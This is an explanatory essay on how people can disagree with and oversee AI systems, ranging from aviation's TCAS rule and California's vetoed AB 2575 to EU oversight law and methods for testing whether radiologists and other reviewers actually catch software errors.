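Most disagreements between a professional and an AI never reach a court. A radiologist who disagrees with the software is more likely to answer to her department head, who can order her to act on its flags, track how often she does, or make her get permission before rejecting one. Professional bodies can also write rules on whether to follow the person or the machine when they disagree. Aviation has had such a rule for one machine for more than twenty years.

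### The rule for collision warnings

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL Boeing were on a collision course near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid them. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend, but the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. The crash killed 71 people, 52 of them children, according to MiGFlug's *The Machine That Overrules the Pilot*.

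German investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. But the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* explains that the pilot's guide to TCAS called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which the investigators thought a pilot could reasonably read as putting the controller first. However, a letter from ICAO (2002), the UN agency for civil aviation, reproduces training objectives from 1997 under which pilots who received conflicting instructions should follow TCAS. FlightGlobal reported that the collision revealed differences in the advice countries were giving their pilots.

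The year before, two wide-body jets carrying 677 people had nearly collided over Yaizu in Japan, and investigators had also found ICAO's rules unclear. ICAO changed them in November 2003. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless doing so would clearly endanger the aircraft. IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews to respond immediately and then inform the controller, and it tells airlines to analyze every such event. The controller must not try to redirect an aircraft whose pilot has reported a TCAS maneuver.

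#### Why the rule makes sense

TCAS issues its instruction about 25 seconds before a possible collision, which leaves no time to investigate a disagreement. It also coordinates the two aircraft, so that one climbs while the other descends. Each instruction is safe partly because the other crew has received the opposite one, so a pilot who does the reverse of what TCAS says endangers a crew that complied. If both crews at Überlingen had followed the controller, they might well have missed each other too. The rule is therefore valuable apart from the accuracy of TCAS, because it stops one crew from following TCAS while the other follows the controller.

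The task is also narrow enough to test, and pilots report what happens when they use the system. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, was preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the aircraft collided. The bulletin describes seven incidents. In five, an inadequate response to TCAS made the situation less safe, and in the other two an accurate response made it much safer. EUROCONTROL chose these examples to teach pilots, so they don't measure how often TCAS is right. Lastly, obeying a false alarm usually requires little more than a brief change of altitude.

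Medical software and general-purpose AI models share some of these features:

| | TCAS | Brain-scan software | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About 25 seconds | Usually minutes | Usually minutes or longer |
| Safety depends on others obeying too | Yes | No | Seldom |
| Narrow task that allows thorough testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost of obeying a wrong output | Usually small | Small for a false flag, large for a missed bleed | Varies with the task |

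The radiologist has time to look again, and her decision doesn't make anyone else's correct decision dangerous. A hospital could still reasonably require a follow-up scan after every unexplained flag, but it couldn't use the aviation rule to justify forbidding her to order a scan that the software marked as unnecessary.

The automated defibrillator found in many public buildings is a closer medical parallel. It analyzes the heart's rhythm and tells a bystander, who has seconds to act and no competing expertise, whether to give a shock. Software that sent a city's ambulances to different emergencies would share the other main feature, coordination, because a driver who chose her own destination could leave someone else without help. A language model that suggests a diagnosis has neither feature.

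Even the aviation rule lets a pilot refuse to descend if she sees a mountain below. This narrow exception covers facts that the system may not have taken into account, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, but not a general belief that the controller knows better.

### How an employer can make people defer

An employer can require workers to defer to a machine even when none of the features that justify deference for pilots are present. It can also discourage overrides without forbidding them, by leaving the person who overrides the machine worse off.

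#### Targets

The best-known allegations concern naviHealth, a company that managed care for older patients after they left the hospital and was owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families allege that an algorithm predicted how long each patient would need in a nursing home, and that the company expected staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. They also allege that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

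A target of that kind would leave little room for judgment. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. A 1% margin gives her ten extra days. Two patients who each need five more days would use up all ten, and after that she could lengthen one stay only by shortening another. If the company applied the margin to each patient separately, she could extend each stay by less than five hours. The predictions might be right on average and still make a bad target, because patients with the same prediction recover at different speeds.

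UnitedHealth's reply therefore doesn't fully answer the complaint, because an algorithm can influence coverage without deciding it if the people who decide lose their jobs for disagreeing with it. In February 2024 the US agency that runs Medicare told insurers they could not end such care based only on a predicted length of stay. That guidance protects the patient but doesn't protect the case manager from her employer.

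#### Approval steps

In 2024 National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 2,300 of its members. According to Healthcare Brew, 48% said automated reports often didn't match their own assessments, and 29% said they couldn't override the AI with their clinical judgment. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so these figures don't show how common the problem is among all nurses. They do suggest that some hospitals have given nurses alerts without the authority to reject them.

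Requiring a nurse to get a doctor's approval before overriding an alert can have nearly the same effect as forbidding the override. Suppose an alert calls for a blood test that takes a nurse ten minutes, and reaching a doctor for permission to skip it takes fifteen. She will do the test even when she is sure the alert is false. The hospital's records will show that she followed almost every alert, and a manager could easily mistake her compliance for agreement.

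Approval can still make sense for overrides that cancel a follow-up scan, which need stronger grounds than those that add one. Requiring it for both would needlessly slow down the safer kind.

#### Discipline and scoring

Discipline can favor deference even if the written policy is neutral. Suppose one nurse overrides 50 alerts in a year and is right about 45 of them. Her colleague follows every alert, including 20 wrong ones. If the hospital investigates only overrides that turn out badly, it will find five mistakes by the first nurse and none by the second, and both will learn that following the software is safer for them.

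Employers also use software to score their staff. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' phone calls at the health system Kaiser Permanente, where software scores her empathy. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), she says she has struggled with the software because she has a hoarse voice. Her complaint raises the same problem as a dispute over an override, because a worker whom software has scored wrongly needs someone with the power to correct the score.

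Hospitals say these fears misdescribe how they use AI. California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition of healthcare organisations, says that providers use AI to assist with care, not to decide it, and that professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility". This may be true of most hospitals' policies, but the unions worry that a nurse can be responsible for a decision on paper while targets, approvals or a short-staffed shift leave her no practical way to change it.

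### California's AB 2575

In February 2026 Liz Ortega, a member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 2575 to protect healthcare workers who disagree with an AI. The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored it. In a statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), Ortega argues that employers press workers to defer to systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that workers also risk blame if they follow bad advice. The statement doesn't name any employer that has done this.

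#### The right to override

The version of 9 April required health facilities to tell workers that they could override an AI's output if they judged this "appropriate for the patient" or necessary to comply with the law. It also barred employers from using technology to replace or limit a worker's professional judgment in patient care. Technology trade groups objected that software that finds tumours on scans had already replaced part of the radiologist's judgment, to everyone's benefit.

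The committee's amendments deleted the ban on replacing professional judgment and limited the notice to overrides necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. The notice was still in the bill when it reached the full Assembly (California Assembly, *AB 2575*, 2026), but the Senate's June amendments removed the notice, leaving a declaration that workers providing direct patient care should "be free to use their professional judgment" within their scope of practice. By the end, legislators had also removed the duty to give workers information about the software, according to CalMatters' final summary (2026).

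That last change would have mattered in practice. The June text, California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026), let workers ask for a list of the clinical decision support systems (software that gives health workers alerts, diagnoses or recommendations) in use. They could also ask which patients each system was meant for, how it had performed in validation and its known limits. Freedom to disagree is less useful to a radiologist who can't find out that the developer tested the software only on adults.

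#### The ban on retaliation

The bill would have prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" overriding the software's output or relying on it. An employer could not have punished someone merely for following a recommendation that turned out to be wrong, for example. A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces labor law.

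The word "solely", which the committee added, would have weakened the ban, because a hospital could have argued that it was disciplining the radiologist for a late note in the patient's record as well as for the override. The bill also expressly preserved the duty to meet the standard of care. The hospital could therefore have disciplined her for rejecting a flag without opening the image. But if she examined the scan carefully and explained what the software had marked, disciplining her for the disagreement alone would have been illegal.

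The ban might not have covered her, because it protected workers "providing direct patient care" and she may never meet the patient. California also generally prevents hospitals from employing doctors directly. Nurses would probably have gained the most from the ban.

#### The bar on blaming the worker

The third part of the bill, AB 2575, would have prohibited the defense that a user's failure to override software was a superseding cause of an injury. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between someone's fault and an injury, so that the person at fault no longer has to pay for it. Suppose software wrongly clears a scan, the radiologist fails to notice, and the patient sues the developer and the hospital. Under the bill, neither could have avoided paying by arguing that the radiologist's failure to override the software was a superseding cause.

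The bill would not have made the developer or hospital pay all the damages. They could still have presented evidence of the radiologist's share of the fault. If a jury set the damages at $1 million and found her 30% responsible, the developer and hospital could have used that finding to argue for a smaller share, but they could not have used her mistake to reduce their own share to zero. The patient could still have sued her.

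California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Together, the two rules would have stopped a company from escaping liability by blaming either the machine or the last person who could have corrected it. This matters when developers' contracts leave final decisions to doctors, as in the Alabama case about heart screening. A person who checks hundreds of outputs a day will miss some errors, and a developer who can pass their full cost to her has less reason to prevent them.

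#### The hospitals' objections

The coalition against the bill included the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. In a letter of 18 August, the coalition argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision, and let them decide subjectively whether to use potentially life-saving information. It also feared liability for correcting mistakes through peer review or discipline, and warned that compliance would cost the most for hospitals that serve poor patients and have little money to spare.

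After the veto, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575* described the bill as prohibiting adverse action against a worker who overrode the software "even when a patient is harmed". This overstates the bill's protection, because its text preserved the duty to meet the standard of care. A patient's injury would not have proved that the worker fell below that standard, but the bill would not have protected a worker who did.

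The worry about review is more serious. A hospital has to check which overrides help patients, as Meehl recommended for clinicians who believe a case is special. Collecting and checking the results isn't retaliation, but if the review finds one nurse's overrides are usually wrong, the hospital may need to retrain or restrict her, and she could then file a complaint. Hospitals might have responded by reviewing fewer overrides, which would have made care less safe.

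#### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Azra Bihorac's commentary *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. Bihorac points out that Newsom didn't discuss the provision on lawsuits in his veto message, so it's unclear from the message whether he opposed that provision too.

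His objection is sound for some disputes. Suppose a nurse dismisses an alert that a patient is getting worse, the patient collapses, and the hospital suspends her. She says the hospital punished her for overriding the software, but the hospital says it was for poor care. To decide who is right, the Commissioner has to know whether a competent nurse could have dismissed the alert.

A labor official can judge other disputes without clinical knowledge. For example, if a manager announces that anyone who overrides more than 5% of alerts will lose shifts, the policy punishes good and bad overrides alike. A future bill could ban such quotas and send disputes about individual patients to the boards that license doctors and nurses, which already judge clinical standards. The veto was therefore a weak reason to leave workers without protection, though it did give a reason to change who decides these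 cases.

Johnson reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for, after they warned that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Both vetoes concerned healthcare. The other vetoed bill, SB 903, would have required a licensed professional to interpret the results when an AI scored a mental health questionnaire, and Newsom objected partly to requiring direct approval of routine screening results. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the new laws but said that unions still had work to do on AI in healthcare.

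#### What AB 1979 does instead

Newsom signed AB 1979, which, according to Nonalgorithmic, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent professional judgment when clinical decision support informs care. The law also bars AI from independently performing tasks legally reserved for licensed professionals and extends medical confidentiality rules to healthcare chatbots.

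AB 1979 puts the duty on the institution, which is sensible because the institution buys the software, sets the targets and decides how many scans a radiologist has to read in a day. It also means that no official has to rule on each override. But its effect depends on what counts as a reasonable step. A hospital might just send staff an annual email reminding them to use their judgment, which would help radiologists much less than abolishing approval steps and giving them more time.

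The law doesn't contain the retaliation ban that AB 2575 would have added, so a worker punished for an override has to rely on older protections. Bihorac notes that saying the clinician keeps judgment doesn't settle what happens when she resists a system her institution has bought and encouraged everyone to use. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for workers, because its human oversight rules focus on whether people are able to intervene.

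### Union contracts

Unions can also negotiate protections without waiting for a legislature. On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI. Goldstein (2026) reports in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* that the AI agreement is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. The contract covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners until October 2029. Eleven days before the ratification vote, 99% of those voting had authorised a strike, although staffing was the main issue.

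The hospital's owner, Allegheny Health Network, said it was extremely pleased with the contract and emphasized wages and benefits. The statement Goldstein quotes doesn't mention AI. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) connects the agreement to healthcare workers' growing concern about AI in medical decisions.

It makes sense to negotiate staffing and clinical judgment together. Some hospitals use software to score how much care each patient needs, and the California Nurses Association says such tools also help assign nurses' workloads. If a nurse thinks the software has scored a patient too low and overrides it, the ward may need another nurse. Her manager then has a financial reason to resist the override, however good her clinical reasons are.

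Nurses elsewhere want influence over software before hospitals adopt it. Cathy Kennedy, then president of the California Nurses Association, told Healthcare Brew that the union wanted contract language giving staff nurses a say in any technology that entered the hospital. Such language could prevent problems that an override can't fix, such as a tool that doesn't show the data behind its alerts.

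One advantage of a union contract over AB 2575 is that unresolved disputes usually go to an arbitrator, and the two sides can choose one who understands hospitals. That would meet part of Newsom's objection. But a contract protects only the workers it covers, and only while it lasts. A promise to respect clinical judgment may not help even a covered nurse if it leaves the approval steps and targets in place.

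### Signs that people cannot use their right to override

Nearly every hospital can produce a policy that leaves the final decision to the clinician. Someone checking whether staff can act on it should look for these signs:

- Overriding takes much longer than accepting. An extra click hardly matters, but a phone call to a busy doctor does.
- The employer rewards agreement with the AI, for example by setting a target close to its predictions or ranking staff by how often they depart from it.
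- Managers investigate overrides that go wrong but not wrong outputs that staff accepted.
- The workload leaves no time to examine the case. A radiologist with ten seconds per scan can't exercise independent judgment, whatever the policy allows.
- Staff can't find out what data the software used, which patients its developers tested it on, or where it is known to fail.
- The override changes the record but not the decision. A nurse can correct a patient's score, say, but the staffing software continues to use the old one.
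- The only person who can hear a complaint about pressure is the manager who applied it.
- Staff continued to accept the software's outputs during a period when it was visibly failing. A low override rate alone proves little, since good software seldom needs correcting, but if a faulty update made one output in ten plainly wrong and staff rejected one in a thousand, something was stopping them from noticing or from acting.

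## Designing and testing a human veto that works

A radiologist who has full authority to reject the software's output, and won't be punished for doing so, may still miss most of its mistakes or reject it mainly when it is right. A hospital therefore has to design its reviews so that she can catch errors, and then measure whether she does.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which names automation bias, requires providers to include a working override. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. In the text published by the European Commission, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although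 the law can waive this for police and border control.

None of these duties applies yet, and those for medical devices start only in August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed them, confirms that if a model is lawfully on the market before the deadline, developers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change its design. The Commission can also limit the oversight duties where product law already protects people equally well. A radiologist could therefore be using software not covered by Article 14 for years after 2028.

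Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises. A human signature doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rule. In its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

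Article 22 may change. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that a Commission proposal would abandon the article's current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

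### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He thinks the policies therefore make things worse, because they legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer complaints about a biased risk score by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

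Laux and Ruschemeier note that the AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk rules if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. A provider that promises human review can therefore exempt its system from the article meant to make that review effective.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The case shows how blame can shift to the person overseeing a system. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes the safety driver as a "liability sponge". The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, but prosecutors charged the driver, who had been streaming a television show. She was careless, but Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, watching a system in which she rarely had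 to step in.

One reply to Green is that the law already requires more than a human presence. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider who merely warns users about automation bias has not met that standard. That requirement would answer Green if regulators enforced it, but enforcement will be difficult because a single decision rarely proves automation bias, and in fields such as hiring, people may disagree about what the right decision was.

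Others reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Htin draws on a list of human roles by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, which includes slowing decisions down and handling situations the system wasn't built for. A reviewer who misses many errors might still be valuable in these roles. But an agency that relies on this defence should say which role the reviewer has and show that she can perform it, because otherwise the defence would excuse any reviewer.

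Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the algorithm. Hospitals could reasonably be asked to do the same, and they can do it more easily than many government agencies because later scans and operations often reveal whether the software was right. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. Green's criticism is therefore best read as a demand to test oversight arrangements, some of which would pass.

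### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can catch an error only if she has information that the AI lacks, or some other way to check its answer. Htin points out that hospitals may buy software because it detects patterns that people can't see. If a program predicts from a normal-looking scan that a patient will have a bleed next week, the radiologist learns nothing by looking at the scan again. She could instead order a different kind of test or check that the scan belongs to the right patient.

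She also needs time. If a careful reading takes four minutes, she can review 120 scans in an eight-hour shift. A hospital that gives her 400 leaves at least 280 without a careful review, regardless of its policy. She has to see the output before anyone acts on it, and she needs enough skill to recognise an error without help. She also needs the authority to act on what she finds and protection from punishment for a sound override.

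Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite recent work with a similar list of requirements: a clinician must not only be present but also have knowledge, attention, authority and a real opportunity to intervene. If any one of these is missing, the others don't help much, because even an expert with ample time can't stop an error without the authority to do so.

### Ways to design the review

#### Judging first and reading twice

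Htin suggests that a sentencing system should make judges enter their reasoning before it shows them a risk score, and prompt them to reconcile the two if they differ. In a hospital, the same rule would keep radiologists in practice and produce a running record of their unaided accuracy, including on scans the software gets wrong.

The drawback is the extra reading time. In MASAI, AI support reduced reading work by 44%, and a hospital that required a full unaided reading of every scan would lose most of that saving. Double reading takes even longer. A compromise is to require the second look only when she and the software disagree, which happened in 260 of 1,000 scans in the earlier example. She would then not recheck the 650 scans that both had cleared, but only two of those contained a bleed.

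#### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Software can also decline to answer when its confidence is low and pass the case to an expert. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau describes a program that rates a bone marrow cell 52% likely to be one type and 48% likely to be another. If it must give a single answer, it reports the first type, and the doctor never learns that the two were nearly tied.

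Human review is more useful when the software refers only the cases it is unsure about. In the earlier example, a reviewer who checked all 10,000 scans raised the number of errors from 50 to about 110. Suppose she instead checks only the 1,000 scans the software is least sure about, and these contain 35 of the errors. At the same rates, she catches 28 and adds about 10 of her own, so the total falls from 50 to 32 with a tenth of the work.

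But nobody reviews 15 of the 32 remaining errors, because the software was confident about them. Gitau notes that neural networks in medical imaging tend to be overconfident, so the number could be higher. The software may also be unable to detect a new kind of failure, in which case it won't refer the affected scans. A hospital can guard against this by also giving the reviewer a random sample of confident outputs. MASAI used a more cautious form of referral, in which the software's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram.

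#### Second reviewers

Suppose two officers check each match from a face recognition system, and each spots 80% of false matches. If they judge independently, a false match gets past both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if each wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, the pair will reject almost 10%. Two-person confirmation therefore suits decisions where acting wrongly is much worse than failing to act, such as an arrest.

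The benefit depends on the two officers judging independently. If the second officer can see that the first has approved the match, he may defer to her as well as to the machine. This is why it matters that the AI Act requires the two people to verify a match "separately". Even then, they may make the same mistake, since a poor photograph can mislead both of them. In the flight simulations by Skitka and her colleagues, two-person crews made as many automation errors as people working alone.

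#### Recording reasons for agreement too

If radiologists have to write a reason only when they disagree with the software, they can finish their shifts sooner by agreeing with it. Requiring a reason for either decision removes that incentive. Gitau recommends that doctors explicitly confirm AI recommendations before these enter the medical record, and that interfaces make disagreement easy.

At 15 seconds each, though, typing reasons for 200 scans a day would take a radiologist 50 minutes, and most of the entries would soon be just "agree". A hospital could ask for a reason after one in 20 agreements, chosen at random, which would take less than three minutes a day, or have the radiologist mark the area she examined. Time stamps take no effort from her, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could use them to look for lapses of attention.

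#### Planting known errors

Airport security systems add fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could test its radiologists in the same way. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) calls such items sentinel tasks and describes two ways to make them. An organisation can alter the AI's output on a case whose answer it knows, or reuse cases that the AI got wrong. Altered outputs are easy to produce in quantity but may not resemble natural mistakes. Past errors are realistic, but an accurate AI makes few of them.

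A hospital should plant errors in old scans with confirmed outcomes, so that no current patient depends on the answer. It should also tell the radiologist that an error was planted as soon as she has responded. Otherwise she may remember the planted false flags as real ones and trust the software less than its accuracy warrants. The main drawback is extra reading time, since planting errors in 5% of cases adds about 5% to the workload.

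### Testing whether the reviewer catches errors

Suppose a hospital plants 40 errors and the radiologist catches 32. Her catch rate is 80%, but luck plays a large part in a sample this small. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or 6.3 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 12 points. Her true catch rate could plausibly be between 68% and 92%. The hospital would need about 250 planted errors to reduce the margin to 5 points.

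The catch rate alone is a bad measure, because a radiologist who rejected every output would catch all 40 planted errors. Suppose one radiologist catches 32 of the 40 and wrongly overturns 2 of every 1,000 correct outputs, while a second catches 38 but wrongly overturns 30 of every 1,000. Over 10,000 real scans with 50 software errors, the first would leave 10 errors and add about 20, while the second would leave two or three and add about 300. Despite the second radiologist's higher catch rate, the hospital would be better off without his reviews unless missed bleeds do far more harm than his mistakes.

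False overrides are harder to measure than missed errors because they are rare. For this software, the break-even rate was about 0.4%. To be 95% confident that a radiologist stays below it, the hospital would need to see her review about 750 correct outputs without wrongly overturning any. A follow-up scan or a panel of experts also has to confirm that those outputs were correct.

#### How testing changes the result

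Planting errors can make reviewers more vigilant. The software in this example makes one error in 200 scans. If the hospital plants errors in another 5% of scans, the radiologist will meet an error about every 18 scans, 11 times as often. People who search images for rare targets tend to find a larger share of the targets when these become more common. She may therefore catch 80% of errors during the test and a much smaller share after it ends.

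The hospital can deal with this by never ending the test. If it always plants errors at the same rate, the extra vigilance is permanent and the measured catch rate describes her normal work. Alternatively, it can plant errors so rarely that they hardly change what she expects, but at one in every 500 scans, planting 40 errors would take 20,000 scans, or 200 working days at 100 scans a day.

The planted errors should also be of the same kinds as the real ones, since catch rates vary so much with the type of error. A hospital that planted only obvious bleeds would get a flattering catch rate and learn little about how often reviewers catch faint ones. It should plant both false flags and bleeds that the software appears to have missed.

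A human veto needs to be tested more than once because both the reviewers and the software change. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) wants agencies to test whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. In his research, people who came to rely on a system that gave direct answers were later worse at spotting even obvious errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved in the United States had received version updates, and each update can change which errors a reviewer needs to look for.

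### Errors too rare to look for

A veto that works today may stop working as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have modelled one reason, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the rarer an AI's errors become, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep looking for them.

Suppose a hospital can't see how carefully a radiologist looks, so it pays her a bonus for each scan on which the final answer is correct. The software errs with probability p, and each error is a missed bleed that does $50,000 of harm. A careful look takes effort that she values at $1 and catches 80% of the errors. Looking carefully therefore raises her chance of earning the bonus by only 0.8 × p, so she will do it only if the bonus is at least $1 / (0.8 × p).

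| Software's error rate | Bonus needed per correct scan | Harm prevented per scan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $4,000 |
| 0.5% | $250 | $200 |
| 0.05% | $2,500 | $20 |

In every row, a careful look is worth far more than the $1 of effort it requires. But once the error rate falls to 0.5%, the bonus costs the hospital more than the harm it prevents. Most of that money is wasted, because a radiologist who accepted every output without looking would still collect the bonus on 99.5% of scans. The hospital may sensibly give up on review, even though review would be worthwhile if it could pay for the effort directly. Wharton adds that managers might delay adopting better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

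Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that rewards only accuracy, however elaborate, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as errors disappear. But the minimum they prove for the general case rises much more slowly than the simple bonus. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.05%, the simple bonus grows 200-fold, while the minimum for someone indifferent to financial risk only a little more than triples.

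The model fits online workers who label data better than it fits doctors. It assumes that the reviewer cares only about pay and effort, and that the employer can withhold a reward but not impose a fine. A radiologist cares about her patients and can be sued for a missed bleed, so she has reasons to look that don't depend on a bonus. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the model assumes this and doesn't test it. The experiments on automation bias are better evidence, and they suggest that even conscientious people search less thoroughly when a machine helps them.

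#### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose rewarding reviewers for catching errors planted in some of their cases, which are called sentinel tasks. Suppose a hospital plants errors in 5% of scans and pays a radiologist $25 for each one she catches. If she catches 80% of them by looking carefully, she earns an average of $1 per scan (5% × 80% × $25), which is enough to compensate her for the effort. The hospital's cost stays at about $1 per scan however accurate the software becomes, because the reward depends on the planted errors rather than the software's own.

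Paying a radiologist a bonus for each planted error she catches works only if she can't tell the planted errors from the rest. The model also leaves out false overrides, since its reviewers either correct an error or accept the output. In a real hospital, the bonus would encourage radiologists to reject anything doubtful. The hospital would have to deduct money for each correct output they overturned, which would require correct answers for a sample of ordinary scans.

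Wharton recommends instead choosing AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. People could then concentrate on the weak tasks, where errors are common enough to be worth looking for. Like referring uncertain cases, this approach is weak when the system fails at something everyone thought it did well.

### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), the source of the 6% drop mentioned in the first section. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths during the examination, and the doctors then used it for some patients and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without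 AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they started using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

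The study was observational, and every centre adopted the AI, so there was no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Anything else that changed that winter could explain part of the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they started using it. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain that result more easily than deskilling could.

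Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the ability but become less attentive because they were used to a machine pointing things out. If so, their attention might return within days of switching the AI off, while a lost skill would need retraining. The study gives hospitals good reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish whether skills fade or how fast.

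The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots do when they fly without the autopilot. This raises an ethical difficulty for doctors that the article doesn't discuss. If the AI helps find cancers, a patient examined without it may receive worse care. Radiologists can avoid the problem by practising on old scans, which would also let the hospital measure their skill regularly. An endoscopist can practise spotting growths on recorded video, but needs a patient or a simulator to practise steering the instrument.

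Practice may not be enough for people who train after the AI arrives. The doctors in Poland had skills to lose, but a trainee who has always worked with the AI may never learn them. Her hospital would first have to teach her to read scans without it, even though that makes her slower for several years.

### When to stop reviewing every case

Sometimes tests will show that reviewers cause more harm than they prevent. The hospital should first check whether they need more time or information, and whether sending them only uncertain cases would help. If neither change helps, it should stop asking people to review every output, because the reviews would slow the work, add errors and give patients a false impression of safety.

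People can still oversee the system as a whole by restricting it to the patients and scanners it was validated on, auditing a random sample of its outputs, and withdrawing it if it starts to fail. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend deciding in advance which results will lead a hospital to restrict a system, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. They also cite a study which found that 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices authorised in the United States had been recalled.

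A small audit can detect a large failure quickly. Suppose the software reads 1,000 scans a day with an error rate of 0.5%, and experts recheck 100 of them without seeing its answers. They would normally find one error every two days. If a faulty update raises the rate to 5%, they should find about five a day. A rule to suspend the software after three errors in one day would have an 88% chance of detecting the fault on the first day and cause a false alarm about once every 70 days. This assumes that the experts recognise every error, but they have only 100 scans to read and can take their time.

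An audit does little for a patient whose scan the software has misread, so it is a good substitute for case-by-case review only when each error is tolerable or the hospital can correct it in time. If the errors are grave and irreversible, and tests show that reviewers can't catch them, neither audits nor case-by-case review make the software safe. The hospital should then not use it for that purpose unless its errors are clearly fewer and less serious than those of the doctors it would replace.

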